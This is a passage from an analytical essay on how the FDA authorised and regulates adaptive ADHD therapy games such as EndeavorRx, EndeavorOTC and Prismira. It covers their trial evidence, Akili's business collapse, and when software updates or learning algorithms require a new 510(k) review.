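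That warning is the more accurate statement. Akili had again admitted only participants who scored −1.8 or lower, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. The summary also describes the teenagers' 2.64-point improvement as nearly three times as large as the 0.93 points in STARS-ADHD. The two treated groups came from different trials, with different ages and medication rules, so the comparison cannot show that the game works better in teenagers.

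The results were weaker on symptom ratings. The teenagers' total score on the ADHD Rating Scale fell by 4.6 points. Akili defined a clinically meaningful change as 10 points or 30%, and about 27% of the teenagers reached the 30% threshold.

The argument for reusing the STARS-ADHD result depends on the treatment having stayed the same. Akili could make this argument because version 3.0 used the same difficulty engine it had tested in 2016 and 2017. A company that had retrained its engine in the meantime would have found the argument harder to make.

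### EndeavorOTC: adults, without a prescription

EndeavorOTC uses the same engine for adults and extends the programme from four weeks to six. Adults in its trial improved much more on the TOVA than either group of younger players, but about a third dropped out. According to Innolitics' *EndeavorOTC*, which reproduces the clearance documents, their reasons included technical faults, time lost from work or school, and not liking the game.

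The main analysis left out everyone who lacked a final test. Akili checked the result by estimating the missing scores, which lowered the average gain slightly, from 6.46 to 6.14 points. This check supports the result if the dropouts resembled other participants with similar characteristics, but it cannot rule out that people left because they felt no benefit.

According to the summary, symptom scores improved by an average of 8.3 points, short of the 10-point threshold. Eleven participants (5%) had side effects from the game, most often nausea or headache, none of them serious. As with the teenagers, the label must disclose that the trial had no sham group and that bias or placebo effects could explain the results.

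Akili defended the design by writing that STARS-ADHD had tested "the exact same device" in children, but elsewhere in the same summary it noted minor differences in software. Both statements can be true if the differences lay outside the therapeutic engine. Whether the device was the same therefore depends on which parts of the program count as the treatment.

### Prismira: another company's software

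Prismira is a stronger test of the precedent because it comes from a different company, Lumos Labs, and uses a different algorithm. Patients tap and swipe through short games, each designed to challenge a particular mental ability, for about 15 minutes a day. Lumos Labs had to persuade the FDA that its adaptive algorithm did not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness from Akili's.

The company's GAMES Study, which was randomised, double-blind and sham-controlled, was a better trial than Akili had run for either of its follow-on products. The groups differed by 0.78 points on the TOVA (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.41, p = 0.015). The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) when the company included outlying scores that it had treated as unreliable.

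The main analysis covered only the 456 of 560 participants who completed the programme and the final test. Lumos Labs called them the "intent-to-treat" population, a term that normally means everyone who was randomised. Both groups lost about 19% of their participants, which makes serious bias less likely but does not rule it out.

Prismira users gained 1.09 points on average, less than the 1.4 that specialists generally regard as the smallest clinically important change. In the summary published by the FDA (2025), Lumos Labs conceded this but argued that the gain was "notably greater than the predicate device", citing EndeavorRx's 0.93 points. That comparison leaves out the control groups. EndeavorRx users gained 0.90 points more than their control group and Prismira users 0.78 more, or about 0.29 and 0.22 standard deviations. The participants in the two trials differed too much in age and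 starting scores for these results to rank the products, but Prismira has not been shown to work better.

Most of the secondary ratings showed no significant difference between the groups, much as in STARS-ADHD. In the one exception, clinicians who did not know which treatment a patient had received rated overall improvement higher with Prismira (p = 0.009). Only two of the 275 people who received Prismira reported a side effect, which was frustration in both cases. Lumos Labs argued that with so little risk, "even small benefits" would justify using the product.

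Prismira also has a wider indication than its predicate. The FDA authorised EndeavorRx for children with a "demonstrated attention issue", and to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing". Neither phrase appears in Prismira's indication, although it mentions improvement on the TOVA. The average participant in Prismira's trial started with a TOVA score of −0.9, which would have disqualified a child from STARS-ADHD. The maker of a later product can therefore rely on the same classification and still make a claim that the original maker did not.

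None of the three clearances included a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes that a maker may carry out without a new submission. The database entry *K243729 Prismira* records that Prismira had no such plan and that its review took 192 days.

### How a clinician-supervised treatment came to be sold over the counter

Section 882.5803 defines the device type as software that provides therapy "as an adjunct to clinician supervised treatment". It also requires labelling for physicians. EndeavorOTC belongs to this type, but adults can buy it without seeing a clinician.

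The definition could mean that a clinician supervises the patient's use of the software, which would make over-the-counter sale very hard to justify. It could also mean that a clinician supervises the patient's other treatment, to which the software is an addition. The FDA evidently accepted something close to the second reading. EndeavorOTC is labelled for use as part of a programme that "may include" clinician-led therapy, medication or education, with a recommendation to speak to a healthcare provider first.

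Akili's brief formal argument for the change was that it had revised the labelling and run human factors tests, which check whether intended users can operate a product safely and correctly. In the comparison table reproduced by Innolitics, Akili concluded that the change of access did not raise different questions.

Such tests can show that people understand the instructions, but not that a buyer has a clinician or even has ADHD. Investigators confirmed every trial participant's diagnosis with a structured interview and used the TOVA to select those with poor attention. A buyer may have had neither assessment. The label also excludes people who have another psychiatric condition alongside ADHD, and some of them may not know they have one.

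The low rate of harm is a fair reason to accept these gaps, since an adult who buys the game needlessly will mostly lose time and money. The larger risk is that someone uses it in place of effective care, and the required warnings reduce that risk only if people read and follow them. Akili still gives the opposite advice for children, explaining on its EndeavorRx website that the prescription version needs a medical professional who can manage the wider treatment and check that the child keeps to the programme.

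Akili was selling EndeavorOTC in app stores well before the FDA cleared it in June 2024. The Digital Therapeutics Alliance's *DTx Product Profile* lists it as available under the FDA's enforcement policy for digital psychiatric devices, the pandemic policy that had also allowed an early release of EndeavorRx. The clearance gave EndeavorOTC a permanent legal basis.

### What happened to Akili

Authorisation did not bring Akili many paying customers. BioPharma Dive (2024) reported that the company had planned for doctors to prescribe the game and insurers to pay for it, but struggled to find insurers willing to do so. Insurers can set their own standard of evidence, and a small gain on a computer test may not have been enough for them.

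Akili went public in 2022 by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company, a listed shell formed to buy a private business. The deal valued Akili at about $1 billion and raised $163 million in cash, according to Fierce Biotech's *ADHD game developer Akili Interactive to be taken private, after $34M sale*. In January 2023 Akili cut nearly a third of its staff. That September it said it would move away from prescriptions and sell directly to users. In a statement quoted in HBW Insight's *Akili Turns Heel, Goes ‘All In’ On OTC Model*, it justified the decision partly by what it believed was "a willingness to pay for the clinical impact of our product".

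In 2023 Akili took in $1.2 million from EndeavorOTC, which it sold directly to consumers, and $523,000 from the prescription product, EndeavorRx, but it lost $59.5 million overall. In April 2024 it laid off 46% of its remaining workforce, including its marketing and medical affairs teams, and began looking for a buyer. At the end of May it agreed to sell itself for about $34 million to Virtual Therapeutics, which makes virtual reality software for mental wellness. The FDA cleared EndeavorOTC about two weeks later.

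Other companies had similar trouble. Axios' *Akili take-private marks end of era for SPAC digital therapeutics* (2024) described widespread market failure among makers of digital therapeutics. Pear Therapeutics, once considered the most mature of them, had its assets auctioned a year earlier. These failures matter for oversight after sale because, with no required postmarket study, much of the work of noticing problems falls to the maker, and a maker that is running out of money has fewer people to do it. They are weak evidence of whether the FDA was right to authorise the products.

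Both of Akili's products were still available after it stopped being a public company. In May 2026 the Apple App Store's *EndeavorRx®* page offered the game by prescription for ages 8 to 17, with the release note "Minor bug fixes, improvements, and security updates". The EndeavorRx website was still directing parents to online doctors in July, and EndeavorOTC cost $129.99 a year in June.

Prismira has taken longer to reach patients. According to *FDA greenlights Lumos Labs’ digital ADHD therapeutic* (Law, 2025), Lumos Labs announced it in December 2025 under a new name, LumosityRx, as a set of 13 games adapted from its consumer brand. In March 2026, nine months after the clearance, Lumosity was still inviting people to sign up for news of its availability (*ADHD Treatment Powered by Brain Training*).

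### The controls as the FDA presented them in 2025

On 6 November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed therapy delivered by generative AI, and the agency's slides began with the digital treatments it had already authorised. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, listed nine products under two regulations. Six, for conditions such as insomnia, depression and substance use disorders, come under section 882.5801, which covers computerised behavioural therapy. EndeavorRx, EndeavorOTC and Prismira come under section 882.5803. Pamela Scott, an assistant director in the FDA's office for neurological devices, is named on the clearance letters for all three later ADHD products.

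She marked the behavioural therapy regulation "Rx only" but not the ADHD one, in line with the decision on EndeavorOTC. A slide headed "Special Controls for Current Regulations" then listed the risks and controls for both. ADHD software was still subject to the 2020 controls of clinical testing, software checks and labelling.

In her slides on generative AI, Scott asked for more. For evidence, she listed a randomised trial with a reasonable control group and good blinding, but neither of the new trials for Akili's follow-on products met that description. She also listed monitoring after sale, which section 882.5803 does not require. The possible harms were much more serious than frustration and headaches. A program might miss a suicidal crisis, mistake a physical illness for a mental one or give a patient invented therapeutic advice. For a missed crisis, she suggested an escalation plan and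 automatic detection of emergencies as possible controls. For the other two hazards, she put only a question mark in the controls column.

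## Fixed, adaptive and learning software

EndeavorRx adjusts to a child from minute to minute during play, yet the FDA authorised it without requiring a plan for later versions. That makes sense if the program itself stays the same, but much less sense if one child's play can alter the game for the next child.

The usual terms separate these cases poorly. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA contrasted "locked" algorithms, the kind it had typically authorised until then, with algorithms that keep learning after sale and may eventually give a different output for the same input. Akin Gump's *FDA's AI White Paper* summarises the agency's view of a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input. The agency's slides in FDLI's *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) put all such software on one line, from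 infrequent updates by humans to frequent updates by computers. EndeavorRx has no obvious place on that line, because it adjusts itself constantly but nobody updates it.

The word "adaptive" adds to the confusion because the FDA's 2019 paper used it for software that learns, while the summary of EndeavorRx used it for a game whose rule for adjusting stays the same. The word is clearer when applied only to software that adjusts to each user by an unchanging rule.

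### What can change

A simple notation helps. Write the behaviour of a program as

y = f(x, s, θ)

where *y* is what the program does next, *x* is the input, *s* is the user state (whatever the program has stored about this user) and *θ* stands for the parameters, which are the same for every user. In machine learning, the maker's computers learn *θ* from data. In simpler programs, engineers choose it. Adaptive software also has a rule for updating the user state after each input:

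new s = g(s, x, θ)

In fixed software, which the FDA calls locked, *f*, *g* and *θ* all stay the same until the maker releases a new version. The user state can still move, so a program can be fixed and adaptive at once. Performance can change in five ways:

| Kind of change | What changes | Example in a game like EndeavorRx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptation | *s*, by a fixed rule | Targets speed up for a child who is doing well |
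| Retraining | *θ*, in a new release | Every month the maker recalculates the difficulty rule from all players' data |
| Continuous learning | *θ*, during use and without a release | Each finished mission slightly alters the difficulty rule for everyone |
| Supplier replacement | A part of *f* that another company controls | A new operating system registers taps more slowly |
| Drift | The patients, data or practice, but not the software | Doctors start prescribing the game to children with milder problems |

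Retraining and continuous learning both change *θ*, but a technical specification from ISO, the international standards body, treats them separately. A maker that retrains its software can test the new version before releasing it to patients, whereas with continuous learning, patients are already using the software when it changes.

Supplier replacement is a small but real problem for EndeavorRx. *Effectiveness of a digital therapeutic as adjunct to treatment with medication* reports that children in STARS-Adjunct played on iPad mini 2 tablets with the game preinstalled. Families now use their own phones and tablets, and a slower touchscreen could affect a game that scores reaction times. The problem is much larger for products built on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that usually belongs to another company.

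The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the advisory committee that Scott addressed, uses "data drift" for a decline in a model's accuracy. But accuracy can also decline because the maker released a bad update. "Drift" is more useful if it means only a change in performance caused by changes in patients, data or practice while the software stays the same. In that sense, even fixed software can drift, and the evidence from its original trial can go out of date.

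### Random variation is something else

Generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content, can give different answers to the same question. The FDA notes in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that makers may intend this variation, and that older kinds of AI model are generally considered reproducible. In the notation, a generative model draws *y* at random from a probability distribution that depends on *x*, *s* and *θ*.

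A model that answers at random can give two different answers to the same input without having changed. If *θ* stays the same, so does the probability of each answer. But under the "same input, same result" definition, such a model is never locked, even if nobody modifies it for years.

Randomness still makes testing harder. A tester has to ask such a model the same question many times to learn how it behaves, and rare bad answers may never come up. Randomness can also hide a real change, because one new answer could come from chance or from a new model.

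### How the game adapts

Akili has not published the code of its Selective Stimulus Management Engine, but several studies describe how it works. The clearest description is in *Enhancing cognitive control in amnestic mild cognitive impairment via at-home non-invasive neuromodulation* (Jones, Ostrand and colleagues, 2023), a study in which older adults with memory problems played the game. When players tap several correct targets in a row, the game gives them less time to respond, so the targets appear to move faster. Their vehicle speeds up when they steer past several obstacles in a row and slows down when they hit one.

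Anguera, Brandes-Aitken and colleagues (2017), in *A pilot study to determine the feasibility of enhancing cognitive abilities*, tested an earlier version that adjusted after every trial (one target or obstacle) to keep the player at about 80% accuracy. Psychologists call this kind of rule a staircase. Jones and colleagues give exact step sizes for a related set of attention tests, ACE-X. After a correct and fast enough response, the time allowed falls by 10 milliseconds. After an error or a slow response, it rises by 40. If *p* is the chance of a correct response, the average change per trial is

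−10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 50*p*

which is zero when *p* = 0.8. Players who do better than 80% face a harder test, and players who do worse face an easier one, until nearly all of them settle around 80%. Akili's own step sizes may differ, but any staircase with a fixed target works in much the same way.

The game also adjusts more slowly. *Proof-of-concept study of an at-home, engaging, digital intervention for pediatric ADHD* describes a version that occasionally replaced a four-minute session with a ten-minute evaluation and used the result to recalibrate the next level, so no clinician had to tune the game. Children in that study played seven sessions a day, compared with five in STARS-Adjunct. Akili had evidently changed the treatment between trials, but this was an ordinary new version of fixed software.

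In the notation, *x* is the child's taps and tilts, *s* is the child's current difficulty level and record of performance, and *θ* includes the step sizes and the target accuracy. The FDA's summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, describes this as a "closed-loop system", in which the game's output affects how the child plays and the child's play determines the next output. The summary describes the performance bounds as "relative to each individual", and Anguera and colleagues also write that the regimen depends on the user's own performance.

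None of these accounts describes learning across patients. The public summary is short and may have left it out, but Akili had to describe to the FDA every function that delivers the therapy, so the reviewers should have seen any such feature. Akili probably could have built one, because the game uploaded performance data during each session in the study by Jones and colleagues.

Akili's patent filings suggest more ambitious plans, though a filing shows what a company wants to protect, not what its product does. Akili Interactive Labs (2020) describes changing a treatment's screens by "non-linear computational analysis" of user data. A later application, filed in 2025 and reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Adaptive Configuration of Computerized Cognitive Training Programs* (2026), describes a system that would estimate how much each task is likely to improve a player's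 abilities and adjust the next screen accordingly. The application's main claim mentions only one user's data, but the model making the predictions would most likely be built from earlier players' results. The product would be adaptive if Akili then left the model unchanged, but it would be retrained software if Akili refitted the model every month.

### Does the FDA count the game as AI?

The FDA apparently does not count EndeavorRx as an AI-enabled device. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, an early list with decisions up to June 2021, has entries for 11 and 17 June 2020 but none for 15 June, the date of the EndeavorRx order. In its briefing for a 2025 meeting, the agency wrote that it had authorised no AI-enabled devices for mental health uses and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that use other technology. Scott named EndeavorRx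 among the current digital mental health treatments at that meeting, so it must belong to the non-AI group.

The FDA's statement is slightly imprecise, because its early list includes an aid for diagnosing autism, which the 2025 briefing itself counts as a mental illness. EndeavorRx's absence from a list is also weak evidence about its technology. The FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, according to its page for the current list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The EndeavorRx summary refers to "adaptive algorithms" but does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning.

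A reviewer who wants to know whether a trial's results will still apply in two years can learn more from how the software changes than from whether it counts as AI. Most early AI devices were locked, meaning they did not change between releases, while a simple staircase procedure can change its behaviour every few seconds.

### Why one trial could cover the adaptation

STARS-ADHD tested the tasks together with the rule that set their difficulty, not a particular level of difficulty. Each child received whatever sequence of difficulties the rule produced. Drug trials often do something similar, when doctors start every patient on a low dose and raise it by a set schedule until side effects appear. Patients end up on different doses, and the trial measures how well the schedule works.

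The 180 children in the EndeavorRx group all started with the same rule for adjusting difficulty, and the difficulty each child faced then depended only on that child's play. The trial therefore ran the rule 180 separate times, and the average result is a fair estimate of the rule's effect on similar children, even if no two children in the trial played quite the same game. A child who uses the product after sale starts with the same rule.

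This works only within limits. The rule may set difficulties that no participant reached if a child is very different from the participants or if someone plays for much longer than they did. For example, Akili sells EndeavorOTC by the year, but its trial in adults lasted six weeks.

The trial also could not show whether the adaptation helped. The control was a word game with different tasks and no adaptive algorithm, so the benefit might come from steering and tapping at any reasonable difficulty. To isolate the effect of adaptation, Akili would have needed a third group that played the same game with the difficulty held constant or set at random. This gap hardly matters for the game as reviewed, because families get the tasks and the algorithm together, but it matters a great deal if the algorithm changes.

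### The same game, retrained every month

If Akili recalculated the step sizes each month from all players' records, it would need a measure to optimise. Children do not normally take the TOVA at home, so the company would probably have to use game data, such as how many missions they finish.

Children may well finish more missions if the game is easier. Retraining that started from the ACE-X step sizes might raise the step after an error from 40 to 90 milliseconds. The average change would then be zero at *p* = 0.9, so children would settle at 90% accuracy instead of 80%. They might enjoy the new version more, and Akili's figures would improve. But if the treatment works because it keeps children close to their limit, the retrained game would be less effective.

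STARS-ADHD would still show that the original rule worked. Most of its safety results would probably still apply too, since an easier version of the same game is unlikely to cause more headaches. Applying its estimate of the benefit to the retrained version would need a further argument, which is hard to make because the trial had no third group. Retraining could be harmless or could remove the whole benefit, depending on how much of that benefit comes from the difficulty rule.

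A new trial of the retraining process would not help much either. A four-week trial would include one monthly version, or two if a release fell during the trial. However many children took part, it would provide only one or two observations of how retraining changes the rule, and none of later versions. Akili could test each version before releasing it, but the evidence would then come from those tests and not from the original trial. Whether Akili would also need a new FDA review is a separate legal question.

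Continuous learning across all players would be worse in this respect, because the rule would change during the trial and the test device would no longer be standardised.

### A new rule for each child overnight

Now suppose the game rewrites the rule for each child every night, using only that child's play. One child might get a rule that aims for 70% accuracy and another a rule that mostly varies the vehicle's speed. This looks like a more radical change than monthly retraining, and the original trial provides even less evidence about it. Each child would play by the reviewed rule only on the first day, and STARS-ADHD measured attention only after four weeks.

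A new trial, however, could cover the nightly version better than the monthly one. If the procedure that rewrites the rules stays the same, each child's current rule is part of that child's user state *s*, so the product is adaptive by the definition above. A trial with 180 children and 20 days of play would include 180 separate runs of the procedure and up to 3,420 rewritten rules (19 for each child). Its average result would be a fair estimate for the next child.

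Whether a change depends on one patient or many is a better guide to what a trial can cover than how often the software changes. When each change depends on one patient, every participant adds another test of the process that changes the software, but when it depends on all of them, the whole trial is roughly one test.

### Where the boundary gets difficult

Some learning across patients has little effect. If EndeavorRx started each new child at the average difficulty that earlier children had reached, but otherwise stayed the same, it would technically be continuously learning software, because a parameter shared by every new user would change without a release. But the staircase would soon correct a bad starting point, so the original trial would remain almost as informative as before. With the ACE-X steps, for example, a child who began with 200 milliseconds too much time would need only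 about 20 correct responses to remove the excess.

A harder problem is a product that counts as adaptive but whose behaviour can change almost without limit. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. A therapy game using this method could give each child a separate neural network, start all the networks from the same parameters and update them by the same fixed rule. Nothing learned from one child would affect another child's network, but after a month the networks might be delivering very different treatments.

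There is a good argument for reviewing such a product like any other. The update rule is ordinary code, which the maker can describe and a reviewer can check. A randomised trial can measure the product's average effect even if nobody understands what each network has learned, just as STARS-ADHD did not require anyone to inspect 180 difficulty curves. The FDA also has experience with devices, such as some insulin pumps, that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. The agency cites this experience in its 2025 briefing but adds that autonomous mental health devices "may warrant different considerations".

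The objection is that no trial can sample enough of the versions that learning software may develop into. If the software chose one of ten game designs for each of 100 missions, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible courses of treatment, and a trial with 180 children would include at most 180 of them.

As stated, the objection also applies to EndeavorRx, which has an enormous number of possible difficulty sequences. But similar settings in EndeavorRx produce similar games. If children do well with targets that allow 500 and 520 milliseconds, 510 is very unlikely to hurt them. A reviewer can also work out the worst case, which is probably a frustratingly fast or uselessly slow game. With a large neural network, small differences in a child's play may lead to very different treatments, so results in one child are a weaker guide to results in the next, and the worst cases are hard to list.

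A trial gives a sound estimate of the average effect even when the software adapts or learns, but an average can hide rare failures. If none of 180 children came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 60. Reasoning about the worst case can make up for much of that uncertainty with a staircase algorithm, which adjusts difficulty by fixed rules, whereas the evidence that an unrestricted learner is safe has to come almost entirely from the trial.

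If the program is rewarded for minutes played, it may also learn to make the game hard to put down, and screen addiction was one of the risks the FDA listed for this type of device. Checking that the update rule had stayed the same would not reveal the problem, because the rule would be working as its maker specified.

International guidance does not yet settle how to treat such products. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers machine-learning devices in general but states that its recommendations for generative, autonomous and adaptive models are not comprehensive.

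The objection is strong against an unrestricted learner and fairly weak against one whose outputs are narrowly limited. If the network could choose only the response time and the vehicle's speed, within the ranges that children had experienced in a trial, reviewers could judge most of the possible treatments from the trial and from what they know about fast and slow games, however complicated the network was. They could not do this if the network could also invent new tasks, rewards or messages to the child, even if its update rule never changed.

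## When a changed program needs a new review

A maker that changes a device already on sale has to decide for itself whether the FDA must review the new version. Under the rule, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker needs a new 510(k) if either of these is true:

- the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device"; or
- the change is a major change in the device's intended use.

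In either case, the maker cannot legally sell the changed version until the FDA clears it. The rule also covers devices authorised through De Novo, including EndeavorRx.

Because of the word "could" in the rule, a maker may have to submit a change for review before anyone knows whether it has an effect. Both improvements and deteriorations count as effects. The rule does not define "significantly", and the FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret the word differently.

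The rule applies to a device that is "about to be" changed, which implies that someone at the company decides on each change beforehand. EndeavorRx's adjustments during play don't require such a decision, because the difficulty rule that produces them is part of the version the FDA reviewed. Continuously learning software fits the rule poorly, because there is no release at which the maker could decide whether to submit.

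### The FDA's questions

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns the rule into a series of questions. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may use another method that satisfies the rule. Slightly simplified, the questions are:

1. Does the maker intend the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for instance by improving clinical results? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
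2. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the maker can probably just document it.
3. Does the change only bring the software back to the specification of the last cleared version? If so, documenting it is again probably enough.
4. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not already control? Significant harm means an injury that needs professional treatment, permanent impairment or death. If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
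5. Does the change require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
6. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).

If none of the answers indicates that a 510(k) is needed, the maker should still consider how extensive the change is. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a submission even if the maker claims the same performance.

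If the maker concludes that a change could have a significant effect, it must make a new submission even if every later test goes well. The maker should also go through the questions again if a test gives an unexpected result.

The maker has to compare each new version with the last one the FDA authorised, not with the last one it released. This matters for software that changes in small steps. In the ACE-X staircase, the 40-millisecond rise after an error keeps players at about 80% accuracy. With a rise of *u* milliseconds, and the same 10-millisecond fall after a correct response, they settle at

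*u* / (*u* + 10).

Suppose a maker raises *u* by 5 milliseconds in each of six monthly releases. No single release changes players' success rate by more than two percentage points, but together they raise it from 80% to 87.5%. The maker has to assess the cumulative change and submit the program for a new review once that change could have a significant effect.

### Documenting a change internally

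A maker that decides not to file a submission must still test the new version and keep the usual record of the change. FDA investigators can ask to see that record. The agency may also learn of the change from the maker's next 510(k), which should describe earlier changes to anything the original submission covered.

The public record suggests that EndeavorRx has changed in this way. The FDA has not cleared a version since December 2023, but the release in the App Store in May 2026 included bug fixes and security updates. Akili probably issued that release after the 2023 clearance and, if so, presumably relied on its own documentation.

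The FDA does not appear to have revised the questions since 2017. Its *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*, a list that runs to December 2025, includes no replacement. In August 2026 its *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* still directed makers to the software guidance and to a companion document on other kinds of change. The quality rules for the documentation changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA adopted the international standard ISO 13485, but the agency considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

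Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime and draft guidance on generative AI. Until the FDA issues these documents, makers of AI products have to work with software guidance that does not mention machine learning.

### Five changes to a game like EndeavorRx

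| Change | Probable result | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New artwork | Document | Whether it affects only appearance |
| Security patch | Document | Whether it affects anything else |
| New operating system | Maker must judge | Whether the game still displays targets and registers taps as before |
| Retuned difficulty rule | New 510(k), unless the effect is clearly small | How much it could change the benefit |
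| Wider age range | New 510(k) | Whether the patients differ from those on the label |

The security patch is the easiest case, provided that the maker has checked for side effects. Purely cosmetic changes to the artwork are nearly as easy. The FDA's example is a new company logo on every screen, which probably needs no submission even if the maker has to edit many software modules. But in a game that treats attention, artwork can be part of the treatment. Brighter targets might be easier to tell from distractions, which would change the task, and flashing scenery might raise the risk of seizures.

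It is harder to judge whether a new operating system calls for a new review. The FDA advises makers to consider how extensive the change is and how it affects the device, but gives no threshold. For EndeavorRx, the obvious worry is that the timing of taps could change. If a new phone registered every tap 50 milliseconds late, children would miss more targets at first, and a staircase like the one in ACE-X would then give them more time until their success rate returned to 80%. A constant delay might therefore matter little. A delay that varied from tap to tap would be worse, because success would depend partly on luck and adjusting the difficulty would not fix that.

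Akili included Android support in its 2023 submission and argued that it "does not present different questions". Akili was already filing for the wider age range and had to describe its other changes too, so the submission does not show that Android support needed a 510(k) by itself.

Two FDA examples about a laboratory analyser help show when a change to EndeavorRx's difficulty rule would need a new review. In one, the maker speeds up the analyser by 20% by shortening the chemical reaction, and needs a new 510(k) because the results might be less accurate. In the other, the maker speeds it up by 5% by moving samples to the testing area faster, and only has to document the change. The size of the gain matters less than whether the change affects the part that produces the clinical result. The difficulty rule is probably such a part in EndeavorRx.

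The maker cannot tell from STARS-ADHD how large a change would matter. Moving children from 80% to 81% accuracy would almost certainly be harmless, while moving them to 90% could plausibly affect the benefit. The maker has to pick a limit somewhere in between, and it has a commercial reason to pick a high one. The FDA encourages makers to discuss unclear cases with its staff but does not require it.

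If the maker retrains the game each month to make it work significantly better, that intention alone is enough to require a submission. The maker could avoid this by aiming only for small gains, or for something other than the clinical result, such as keeping children interested. But it would still have to consider whether the change could also make the game easier.

The wider age range does not require any change to the program. The companion document, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), tells makers to compare the old and new patients on demographics, diagnosis, prognosis, other illnesses and potential for complications. If any of these differ, the maker probably needs a new 510(k). Teenagers differ from younger children at least in age, so Akili had little choice but to submit one. The test is fairly strict about changes in who uses the product and gives makers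 much more discretion over changes in its effects on patients.

### What a 219-day review means for monthly updates

The FDA received Akili's submission for version 3.0 on 8 May 2023 and cleared it on 13 December, 219 days later, according to the 510k Database's *K231337 EndeavorRx* (2026). A maker that retrained its product every month would have produced about seven more versions in that time. If each version needed its own clearance and each review took that long, about seven versions would always be awaiting clearance, and patients would be using software about seven months old. If the maker instead submitted its newest version only when the previous review ended, patients would get fewer than two updates a year instead of twelve.

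The 219 days come from a single case and may not be typical, and version 3.0 came with a new clinical study for the FDA to assess. The FDA may also have spent some of that time waiting for Akili. The FDA's clearance letter gives 13 November as the date of receipt, probably because Akili sent in more information then.

The current average is shorter, but still too long for monthly releases. In the first half of 2026, 510(k) clearance took about 156 days on average, seven or eight days longer than before, according to figures from BTIG analysts reported by MedTech Dive. That is enough time for about five monthly versions. MedTech Dive also reported that a draft agreement between the FDA and industry would lower the target from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, which is still enough time for nearly four. The FDA missed its target for total 510(k) decision time in fiscal 2024, according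 to its own performance report.

In a shorter procedure called a Special 510(k), the FDA relies on summaries of the maker's design checks and aims to decide within 30 days. It may suit changes that do not alter the intended use or fundamental technology. A maker could conceivably release a new version each month this way if it could show with routine tests that each one was safe and effective, though the version in use would always be one behind the version under review. A change to the difficulty rule would probably not qualify if it needed a new trial in children.

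When a change needs a trial, the review may account for less than half of the delay. Akili's study of teenagers finished on 1 September 2022, 249 days before the FDA received the submission. Clearance came 468 days after the study finished, and that figure excludes the time taken to recruit and treat the participants.

### The argument for monitoring instead of review

In December 2019 Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen argued in *Science* that regulators should handle updates differently. Their article, *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, is about what they called the "update problem", the question of whether a regulator should authorise only the version of an algorithm it has reviewed or one that can go on learning.

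1. Freezing an algorithm gives up the improvement it could gain from new data. Freezing doesn't keep it safe either, because patients and medical practice change around it.
2. Reviewing every change is unworkable, because learning software can change much faster than a regulator can review it.
3. Regulators should therefore concentrate on continuously monitoring and assessing the risks of algorithms in use, and less on planning for future changes.

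The point about drift is the strongest because it applies even to software that never changes. The benefit lost by freezing a program is harder to estimate. An image-reading program might well improve with more images, but nobody has shown that a retrained EndeavorRx would work better than the original.

The FDA lets makers document many changes internally, so the premise that every change needs review overstates the present rules. But it holds for the changes that matter most here. Makers usually retrain software to improve its performance, and a significant improvement in clinical performance calls for a new 510(k). The review times above suggest that frequent updates of that kind are impractical if each needs its own submission.

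I find the conclusion less convincing for a product like EndeavorRx, because monitoring works only if someone can measure the benefit.

A program that looks for cancer in scans can be checked against later biopsies, but EndeavorRx has no similar check because data from the game may show only that the game has become easier.

Even with regular TOVA tests, the numbers would be a problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two versions at the usual 5% level, the maker needs roughly

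16*σ*² / *δ*²

patients on each version, where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual changes. In STARS-ADHD, *σ* was about 3.15 points and the game's advantage over the control was 0.90. Detecting the loss of half that advantage (*δ* = 0.45) would take about 780 children on each version, all tested before and after treatment. Detecting its complete loss would take about 200. And because treatment lasts four weeks, the results for a monthly version would arrive only once the next version had replaced it.

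Monitoring also finds a problem only after patients have encountered it. That may be acceptable for a game whose main side effect is frustration, but much less so for software that could miss a suicidal crisis. Monitoring depends on the maker having enough staff and money to do it, and Akili was running short of both by 2024.

The four authors extended their argument to medical AI software as a whole in 2020, in *The need for a system view*. They wrote that regulators should assess the whole system in which people use an algorithm, and acknowledged that this would be a serious challenge for an agency used to regulating products. In 2025 *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, by Babic, Cohen and other colleagues, examined the FDA's database of adverse event reports and found it insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. So the monitoring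 that the 2019 argument relies on was still largely missing six years later.

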